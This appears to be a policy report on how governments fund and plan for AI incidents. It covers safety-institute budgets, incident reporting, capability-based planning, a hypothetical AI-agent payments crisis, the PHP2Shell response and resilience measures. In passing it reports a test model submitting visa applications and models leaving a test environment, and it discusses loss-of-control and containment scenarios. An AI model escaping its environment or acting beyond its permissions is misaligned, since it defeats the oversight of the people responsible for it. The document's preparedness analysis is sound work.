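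The most practical project is a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a channel for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

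The consequences for a company that ignored the warning are unclear. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), and participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But some of the force's members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon is a large customer. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A company that wanted to keep such a contract would have a good reason to report its incidents, though the incentive is weaker for firms that sell little to the government.

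### What Congress may change

The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without a full budget. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and negotiators have not yet agreed on how much science agencies will receive or on what conditions, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary funding normally continues at the previous year's levels, so CAISI probably still has about $10 million or $11 million.

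Congress has already shown that it will not simply accept the administration's request. Gates and Szakal's slides include a House version of the NIST budget that provides $1.3 billion, about 50% more than the administration requested, and restores the programme for small manufacturers. In the Senate, the Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and other agencies as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". Preparedness work will probably have to compete for money on the same grounds, at least in this year's bill.

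Some members of Congress want to make CAISI permanent. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions. That is almost four times what the administration requested.

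The draft also contains a provision to override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft could increase CAISI's funding while weakening the state rules under which companies now report incidents. This would improve preparedness overall only if a federal reporting duty replaced those rules.

Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. The draft was written by members of both parties, which may help it there. The new majority could reject the cut to CISA, establish the Super Intelligence Force in law, or make the voluntary reporting system mandatory. All of these would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The majority could hold hearings without either, and the force's report is due only weeks after the new members arrive.

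### China

China's plans set more numerical targets for AI adoption than any American document. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes the initiative part of the country's main economic programme.

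The same initiative calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. It also directs officials to assess the risk that AI poses to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. On paper, China has all the parts of a preparedness track, but the adoption goals have percentages and dates, while the safety goals have neither. A provincial official can show Beijing progress on adoption by counting the factories that have installed AI, but would find it much harder to show that an early warning system would work.

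China also orders companies to take precautions. Under rules from 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so only part of the system protects against accidents and misuse. A single article of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This is a weak pairing because neither commitment depends on the other.

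China divides responsibility among several bodies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI+. The internet regulator oversees public AI services, and the emergency authorities would help respond to a disaster under the national response plan. China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. A network of research institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes, but it is not a regulator.

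Any estimate of how China divides its spending between AI competitiveness and preparedness would be little more than a guess. State investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025, but cities and provinces also offer cheap computing, land and investment. Spending on preparedness for AI risks is mixed with ordinary spending on policing, censorship and disaster management.

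### The European Union

The European Union relies more on law for preparedness. Aletihad (2026), an Emirati news service, contrasts the voluntary American order with the EU's AI Act, which sets binding rules for high-risk systems and the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks found, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

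Companies bear most of the cost of these duties, so a comparison of public spending will understate the EU's interest in AI risk. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training models. The Commission expected €150 billion of the total to come from private investors, so most of the headline figure was not a public commitment.

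The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and also helps to promote European AI. Having both roles could make it easier for the office to spot conflicts between the two aims, or to settle them quietly in favour of industry. Member states enforce much of the AI Act and run their own hospitals and emergency services.

The EU relies mainly on general emergency arrangements to respond to AI incidents. Its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 encourages households to be able to manage alone for 72 hours. The EU has also set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of private cyber specialists who can help after a major attack. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals would qualify like any other, so the money is useful preparation for AI incidents even though it is not in any AI budget.

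The EU AI Act links competitiveness and safety by making safeguards a condition of selling to the European market. This gives companies a strong incentive, but it does not oblige any government to prepare. The European Commission also does not make AI gigafactory funding depend on money for resilience.

### Canada, Australia and Singapore

Smaller governments often publish figures that are easier to compare. The most convenient comparison is between funding for a national AI safety institute and the larger sums for computing, talent and industry.

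Canada published a new national strategy in June 2026, two years after a federal budget that put C$2.4 billion into AI. About C$2 billion of the 2024 money was for computing capacity. The Canadian AI Safety Institute received C$50 million, about 2 percent of the package, and another C$50 million was to help workers whose jobs AI might affect. Together, the institute and the support for workers made up about 4 percent.

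Canadian announcements overlap much as British ones do. In November 2025 the government promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of it came from money that earlier budgets had set aside.

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep people safe. The government listed more than A$460 million of existing funding for AI and gave A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute. It had earlier considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. The institute therefore has to supply expertise to regulators who may know their own industries much better than they know AI. The industry department leads the plan, which keeps work on growth and safety close together but may give growth more weight.

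Singapore is well prepared to adopt AI. In 2024 the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, talent and industry. Its AI safety institute grew out of a research centre for digital trust that had received S$50 million in 2022. The agency that promotes Singapore's digital industry also writes much of its guidance on AI governance, and in 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council under his own leadership. In a small state with one level of government, this arrangement can get a warning to the right minister quickly, but it also leaves fewer independent bodies to object if the government is moving too fast.

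| Country | Money for competitiveness | Money for a safety institute | Institute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5 billion pledged for AI in science | $27 million requested for CAISI | 0.5% |
| Canada | C$2.35 billion (2024 package, excluding the institute) | C$50 million | 2% |
| Singapore | S$1 billion over five years | S$50 million, from 2022 | 5% |
| Australia | A$460 million in existing programmes | A$29.9 million | 6% |

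Measured the same way, Britain's institute received 12 percent of the main AI settlement of June 2025. The ranking is rough because the American request is for one year, while the $5 billion pledge may take longer to spend, and because the Canadian competitiveness figure includes the C$50 million for workers. As in the British count, the rows leave out the ordinary budgets of hospitals and police, and much of an institute's work is prevention. The figures still support the modest conclusion that in each country, the institute that studies the risks receives a small fraction of the money for building and using AI.

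The sums also come from different stages of the budget process, and few of them are actual spending. For CAISI, two members of Congress proposed authorising $100 million a year, the administration requested $27 million, and Congress last allowed up to $10 million. A newspaper that reported the proposed figure as CAISI's annual budget would be giving ten times what Congress had allowed. An authorisation only permits a later budget to include the money. Even after Congress passes a budget, agencies have to plan their spending, and the timeline in Gates and Szakal's slides includes an executive branch review of NIST's 2026 plan.

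### Do governments see resilience as an advantage?

Most of these governments include risk management in their AI policy, but they differ more in their reasons for including it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, observes that the American, Chinese and EU strategies all include managing risk but do not treat it as a source of national advantage. He considers this a mistake, because a country that suffers less damage from AI keeps more of the gains.

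The American texts only partly fit his description. In the June order, Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", and the request for CAISI presents testing as a way to win customers abroad. Both treat security as an advantage for American AI products, since foreign buyers may prefer products that are well tested. But neither suggests that the United States would get ahead because its hospitals and power companies recover quickly when an AI system fails.

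Chinese officials usually say that the government must coordinate development and security. In this view, safety is closer to a condition for growth than a cause of it, and officials must prevent serious accidents or unrest because these would interrupt the development programme. Jackson's description fits the AI+ initiative well, since all its numerical targets are for adoption.

The EU is the hardest of the three to classify. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, on the theory that people and firms will use AI more if they trust it. This is an argument that regulation helps companies compete, although it again concerns the product more than the society around it. The Commission has also become less confident in this argument. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly to reduce the burden on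 European companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules help them compete.

Jackson's observation therefore holds if "risk management" means the ability to absorb and recover from AI failures, but it is too strong if the term also includes secure and trustworthy products, which governments readily advertise. The British Treasury came closer to his view when it made an economic case for October's security funding.

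## Planning for and responding to AI incidents

An agency with money and a mandate can still fail in an emergency because nobody agreed beforehand who would act. Before an AI incident, a government can get information from developers, test models, think through what might go wrong, and decide who will have the authority to respond. Planning and response both cost little compared with a supercomputer, and governments can adapt much of what they need from their existing cyber and disaster plans.

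### Learning about a model before it causes trouble

Developers usually know what a new model can do before anyone else. The five leading American developers have published safety frameworks, but CNAS (2025) notes that these are voluntary and that competition may lead companies to share less. In 2024 Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems can do. The following year, it published a brief summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. A bank that wanted to know whether the model could attack its software would have had to wait for this information, while criminals could already use the model to try.

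CNAS would keep reporting voluntary for now. But it wants Congress to protect employees who warn the government about a danger, because existing protections mostly cover illegal conduct, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. It also wants officials to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case companies stop cooperating. The plan could be based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on advanced models. Critics saw this as stretching a defence power to regulate a peacetime industry, and Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. The act's main powers had lapsed by the time CNAS wrote, so a plan that relied on them would not have worked.

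Government testing gives officials evidence that does not depend on a company's word. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). American agencies struggle to hire people for this work. CNAS found that the best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's 2025 budget request paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. Test results also have to reach the people who would deal with an attack. If a laboratory finds that a model can break into widely used banking software, banks need to know, preferably before the model goes on sale.

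Many governments decide what to prepare for with a risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. This works well enough for floods, which have long records, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it works badly for AI because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when particular capabilities will arrive. Even a correct ranking can mislead planners. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. The assessment behind the British register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. British officials class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, so the register gives departments little reason to plan for a sudden AI emergency.

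### From scenarios to missing capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security that does not require a forecast. Planners imagine a wide range of crises, list what a government would have to do in each, and look for capabilities that would help in many of them.

The team starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber incidents. For each kind, it picks three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyber incidents, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looks for a scenario that fits each one. This keeps it from writing eight versions of the crisis it already fears.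 The American government's planning lacked this variety in the 2000s, when 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

Next, the planners work out which tasks the scenarios demand. They describe each capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means stopping AI systems that are already in use. They list 65 of these pairs.

Raters then take each capability and each scenario together and answer three yes-or-no questions:

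- Applicable (*A*): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (*D*): could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Necessary (*N*): would the response fail without it?

They also score effectiveness (*E*) and harmful side effects (*X*) from 1 to 3, and give their reasons before their scores. Each scenario has a severity (*S*), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to human existence. If a capability is applicable but not deployable, the government has to build it in advance.

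As an illustration, take a scenario in which AI agents flood a payments network with duplicate transfers. Nobody intended it, many firms run the agents, and the agents act without approval. A planner might rate the containment of deployed agents as applicable and necessary but not deployable. Effectiveness could be 3, because containment would end the flood, and side effects 2, because it would also stop agents that were doing useful work. Severity would be 1. Whether containment counts as a priority then depends on the government's decision rule:

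| Rule | Condition | Does containment pass here? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret: helps without backfiring | *A*, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only: changes the outcome | *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Do-no-harm: costs only money and effort | *E* ≥ 2 and *X* = 1 | No |
| Load-bearing: has no substitute | *N* and *E* ≥ 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case: matters in the severest scenarios | *N*, *E* ≥ 2 and *S* = 3 | No |

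A capability's final score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. In the team's pilot, two kinds of coordination scored highest under nearly every rule: mobilising institutions, and acting jointly with other countries. A government could therefore start with these before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed systems came first with 32 percent. Coordination seems to be useful almost everywhere but seldom to end a crisis by itself.

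The pilot is too small to support a spending decision. Team members, rather than a panel of experts, rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs, so five ratings per pair would require 9,100 ratings from each expert. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so each country has to check separately what its own agencies can do. It does not cover when a government should act or how it should divide a budget.

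Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them may in effect have none, which would matter a great deal for budgets if it held up. This is probably too strong, because a country that could find a runaway system but not shut it down could still warn its hospitals and ask other countries for help. The result better supports testing capabilities together, since a gap in one may not show until another depends on it.

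### Agreeing on authority and rehearsing

Britain could use the method in its existing National Capabilities Assessment. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment, which covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and was the first to be challenged by a red team. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment still needs a set of AI scenarios and a named body to work out what AI emergencies would require across departments.

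A government can close some gaps at very little cost by naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts it already has at AI laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators. Officials often leave this too late. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, people built their response networks while the crisis was under way, according to Chatham House research cited by Mengesha and colleagues.

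Officials also need to know their legal powers in advance, because a typical American regulation takes two to three years to complete. CNAS therefore recommends policy playbooks, which would list the powers officials could use if a model became dangerous and the people they must notify. Technical staff would have separate incident response playbooks for containing and repairing the damage. Both kinds of playbook need regular revision. The American government's National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial update.

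Exercises are a cheap way to find out that a plan does not work. CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and non-profits talk through an imagined incident. In a demanding exercise, someone would call the cloud company's real emergency number, and the official who orders a shutdown would be asked to name the law that allows it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment, so organisers can now base an exercise on loss of control partly on a real incident.

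Mengesha also proposes that companies and agencies file their plans in a registry run by a public authority. For each scenario, a developer, cloud provider or infrastructure operator would state what would trigger its response, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. Officials could then spot plans that clash, as when a developer intends to switch off a model that a bank needs for its recovery. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act on their own triggers might forfeit a bond. The triggers would be hard to set, because people will stop taking them seriously if they cause too many false alarms, and harm will build up before anyone acts if they are too lax.

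### A payments network in trouble

Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Friday, an American network that moves money between banks receives three times its usual number of payment requests. Thousands of businesses use AI agents to pay suppliers, and many of the agents have begun sending the same payments repeatedly. The agents run on several cloud services, but most use the same frontier model. Nobody knows yet whether this is an attack or an accident.

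The network's operator would probably detect the problem first, because it can see the volume of requests. It can slow or refuse requests under its own rules, which protects the system within minutes but also delays wage and rent payments. The operator cannot easily tell which requests come from agents, or whose agents they are. The developer and the cloud companies know more about this, but each sees only its own customers. In their global research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. The operator could then block the faulty agents and let other payments through.

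By 2.30 p.m. somebody has to grade the incident. American cyber agencies treat an incident as major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, among other things, the economy or public confidence, and this one probably qualifies. CNAS wants a definition specific to AI that would distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that spread to critical infrastructure. The payments incident could still be any of these, so it would be safer to grade it by how many people it affects and how fast it is growing, and to leave the cause for later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification for nuclear incidents is a useful precedent because it lets countries understand one another's reports without having to agree on terms during an emergency.

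The operator and the banks then have to notify the authorities. American banks must tell their regulators about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and the Treasury is the lead agency for the financial sector's security. The AI developer has different obligations, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares across jurisdictions.

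| Rules for AI developers | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |

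None of these deadlines fits the payments case well. California's 24-hour deadline applies to danger to life and the EU's two-day deadline to irreversible disruption, but banks can reverse most duplicate payments. Even 24 hours is very slow when software can send thousands of payments a minute. Reports made within a day or two help investigators and other companies, but to stop the incident, officials need a direct line to someone at the developer who can act. The early-warning channel that the Super Intelligence Force is building might provide one. Mengesha and colleagues add that reporting laws are written for recipients who can trace, contain and repair the problem, but a state office that received a report about the agents might not be able to do any of these.

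Private companies are best placed to contain the incident. The developer can suspend accounts, cloud companies can stop the agents' servers, and businesses can withdraw their agents' access to the company bank account. Most would probably cooperate. The difficult case is a cloud company that wants a legal order before it disconnects paying customers, and CNAS's review of emergency powers suggests that American officials would struggle to write one:

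- CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, can order federal civilian agencies to act within hours or days. In 2024 it made them disconnect a vulnerable networking product within two days. But these orders do not bind private companies, except where they run systems for the government.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only emergencies that arise wholly or largely abroad.
- Declaring a national emergency would unlock more than 130 other legal powers, but somebody would have to find one that fits on a Friday afternoon.

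Containment could also cause harm. A hospital may use the same model to summarise patient records, so the developer should try to suspend the faulty accounts before switching off the model for everyone. If the agents run on an open-weight model, no developer can switch it off, and responders depend on the cloud companies and the agents' owners to stop them.

By 4 p.m. customers have noticed. The network, the banks and the Treasury need to give them the same instructions, above all not to resend a payment that seems to have failed. If officials say nothing, people may hear rumours and rush to withdraw cash, turning a technical fault into a cash shortage. But giving too much detail about the cause may help someone repeat it. A bank regulator, a cyber agency and an AI company could each reasonably expect to speak first, so they should agree on the order beforehand.

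Recovery would begin with finding and reversing duplicate payments, which banks know how to do. Deciding when to let the agents back is less familiar. A bad instruction might survive in an agent's stored notes or in its messages to other agents, so restarting the software could trigger another flood of payments. The developer can test its repair, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could check it if the company agreed. The network could also readmit agents gradually, with a spending limit for each and human approval for large payments.

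A review should then establish what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless investigations, because people close to an incident are more honest when they do not expect punishment. The investigators would need records from the network, the banks, the cloud companies and the developer, some of which may be preparing to sue one another. CNAS wants a permanent mechanism for such reviews, which could settle access to records in advance. The review might also find that a month earlier an engineer had fixed a smaller burst of duplicate payments within minutes. This would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the engineer had been able to report it somewhere, other companies might have checked their agents in time.

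### What governments have in place

On paper, China's arrangements are the most complete. Zhang and colleagues describe four phases in its emergency law: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. The February 2025 emergency plan calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers all four phases, advising companies to prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their own response afterwards.

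The guide would help a Chinese developer grade an incident like the one on the payments network, but it is written for AI providers, so the network and its banks would need their own plans. Zhang and colleagues also consider China's preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

Chinese authorities have shown that they can act quickly. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Stopping agents on private clouds during a disaster is harder than restricting software in state-controlled organisations beforehand.

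Britain is at an earlier stage. On 12 October 2026, ministers announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers will also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. They still have to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The most developed part of the announcement covered prevention and repair. Two pilots had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

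The government also wants to find out how organisations could identify and report near misses. Such reports would let it learn from failures that did no harm, but companies have little reason to report an embarrassing event that nobody else noticed. The EU's code removes part of the risk of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Britain could do the same, and could publish the lessons without naming the company.

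The United States has many of the parts of a system for responding to AI incidents but has not fully connected them. CNAS wants AI companies to help revise CISA's playbooks and to join the planned centre for sharing warnings about AI threats, since AI and cloud companies may be the first to detect an incident. The centre would also need legal protection for what its members share. When CNAS wrote, the law that protected companies' reports from disclosure and lawsuits had lapsed. CNAS also favours discussing response methods with adversaries, because an incident could cross borders before diplomats could arrange a meeting.

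Australia has a national AI plan and a new safety institute, but some Australians also want a crisis plan, including Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, who drew attention in The Strategist to China's emergency plan. A short plan naming a lead minister, a technical adviser and a contact at each major AI company would cover what matters most in the first hour, so Australia could act on their case without copying China's plan.

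### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 tested how quickly companies, volunteers and governments could work together. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers called the flaws PHP2Shell.

The first two months of the PHP incident went fairly well. The security firm Calif audited PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models (Barnes, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, 2026). On 11 August, Calif reported the flaws it had found. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, made fixing them its top security priority. It sent the fix confidentially to companies that distribute PHP so that all users could update at the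 same time (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026).

Rumours of the flaws then appeared on social media on 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning Chainguard, one of the companies with advance access, published software containing the fix, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) called the process a model in some ways but said it broke down "at the moment of truth".

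Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports do not hold up. The evidence is mixed. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). But the PHP Foundation examined several attack programs circulating on 20 October and found none that worked. A rule that set out in advance who could end the secrecy early, and on what evidence, would have spared Chainguard from deciding alone.

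The repair took 71 days from Calif's report to the release, but attackers can move much faster. Attacks began about 90 minutes after WordPress, the website software, fixed a serious flaw in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). With PHP, mass activity also began shortly after the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026).

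On release day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Firms such as Cisco and Fortinet published advisories, while governments urged everyone to install the fix at once (Kovacs, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). InfoQ reported that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed. An up-to-date list of their own software would have saved them hours. At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses that ran PHP, or 15 percent, could not receive the official fix because their versions were too old.

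The worst delay had begun earlier, in 2024, when an outside audit found one of the flaws. The small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair that would not break other people's software. Nobody then knew how to turn the flaw into an attack, so the work stalled repeatedly. The Foundation called this "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026) and has changed its procedures so that a similar problem would reach its leaders sooner. Two years after the audit, researchers with AI tools could exploit a flaw that had looked harmless. Governments that maintain lists of known weaknesses should therefore recheck old entries whenever AI models improve substantially.

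Accounts of the damage differ. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described a new form of the attack that "ravages servers". Both could be right if most large sites updated quickly and attackers turned to sites still running old versions. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Limited damage cannot settle that question, because a successful response would also produce it.

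### What ordinary emergency plans already cover

The PHP incident was an ordinary software emergency that AI helped to uncover, and ordinary methods dealt with most of it. They would also deal with much of the payments incident. A shop that cannot take cards needs cash and a paper record whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal or a flood. Existing plans also cover emergency meetings, public warnings, back-ups and the order in which to restore services. Writing a separate set of these plans for AI would waste money and might leave two agencies each waiting for the other to act.

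Mengesha and colleagues' pilot supports the same conclusion, though only tentatively because it used few ratings. They measured the gap between the capabilities a crisis demanded and those a government could improvise. The gap was 36 percent for cyber scenarios and 38 percent for biological ones, where existing institutions could take on part of the work, but 62 percent for loss of control. Countries with good cyber plans should therefore probably start by adding AI developers and cloud companies to them, and put most of their new effort into tasks those plans don't cover.

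Those tasks include tracing an agent to its owner, getting a developer's records quickly, checking that a repaired model is safe to restart, and learning from strange behaviour that broke no security rule. The hardest task is containing AI models, the computing power they run on, the systems already in use, and the infrastructure around them. In the pilot, containment was the only family of capabilities that the worst scenarios required and the less severe ones did not.

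A government that could do all this could also shut down a lawful service it disliked, so legislators should set limits on these powers in law before an emergency. The rules for CISA's directives are a reasonable starting point, since they require "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable".

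## What builds societal resilience to AI

The harm from an AI incident depends partly on the society it hits, including whether hospitals have back-ups, whether laid-off workers have an income, and whether people believe public warnings. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. For faked videos, teaching people to recognise them is resistance, labelling them while platforms keep running is absorption, telling the public afterwards what was false is recovery, and making the people who spread them legally liable is adaptation.

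Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. Most of the measures were developed for older problems, so governments have to judge them largely by how well they worked against epidemics, storms and ordinary crime.

Weakness in one area can also undo good work in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but delays continued because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail.

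### Where a measure interrupts harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by when they interrupt harm, assuming that a capability exists and that people have it. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact once the initial harm has occurred.

Suppose that three days before an election, a group posts an AI-generated recording in which an official seems to announce that some polling stations have moved. The initial harm is that voters believe it, and the wider impact is that some of them don't vote and many people doubt the result.

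Avoidance could include criminal penalties for interfering with elections, and a requirement that people prove they are human before opening a social media account. Penalties would do little to deter a group in a country that won't prosecute it. For defence, platforms could label the recording or attach a correction, and the election office could publicise a single place where voters can check polling stations. Remedy could start with an open investigation. In an extreme case, officials could hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. But a rerun is expensive, and the losing side may demand one without good evidence.

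Several imperfect measures can greatly reduce harm when combined. If avoidance deters half of 100 such attempts and defence defeats 60 percent of the rest, 20 succeed. If remedy then halves the damage from each, total harm falls by 90 percent. This result depends on the measures failing independently. If the correction and the official polling information rely on the same social media platform, one outage could disable both.

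The framework helps planners notice gaps, such as the lack of a procedure for disputed results in a country with strict election laws. It does not show which measure to fund, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples. They recommend that governments repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, and measure whether those responses work. Society can be slow to do this, and took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

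### Cyber defence: finding flaws and fixing them

AI models can search software for security flaws much faster than people. But finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone confirms it, reports it and writes a fix, and the people who run the software install it.

Some of the best public evidence on what builds resilience to AI comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to help security researchers find and fix flaws with its most capable models. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and lists its findings in a public ledger. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers had fixed only 4 percent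 of the flaws reported to them.

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger has a higher figure for repairs.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
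| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The two counts are compatible. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI website, the dashboard includes every flaw that maintainers have released a repair for, and 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Even the higher count gives a repair rate of 12 percent, so most of the reported flaws are still open.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the number without a repair tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. In May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, or 6 percent, according to a post on the security site Openwall (2026). The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

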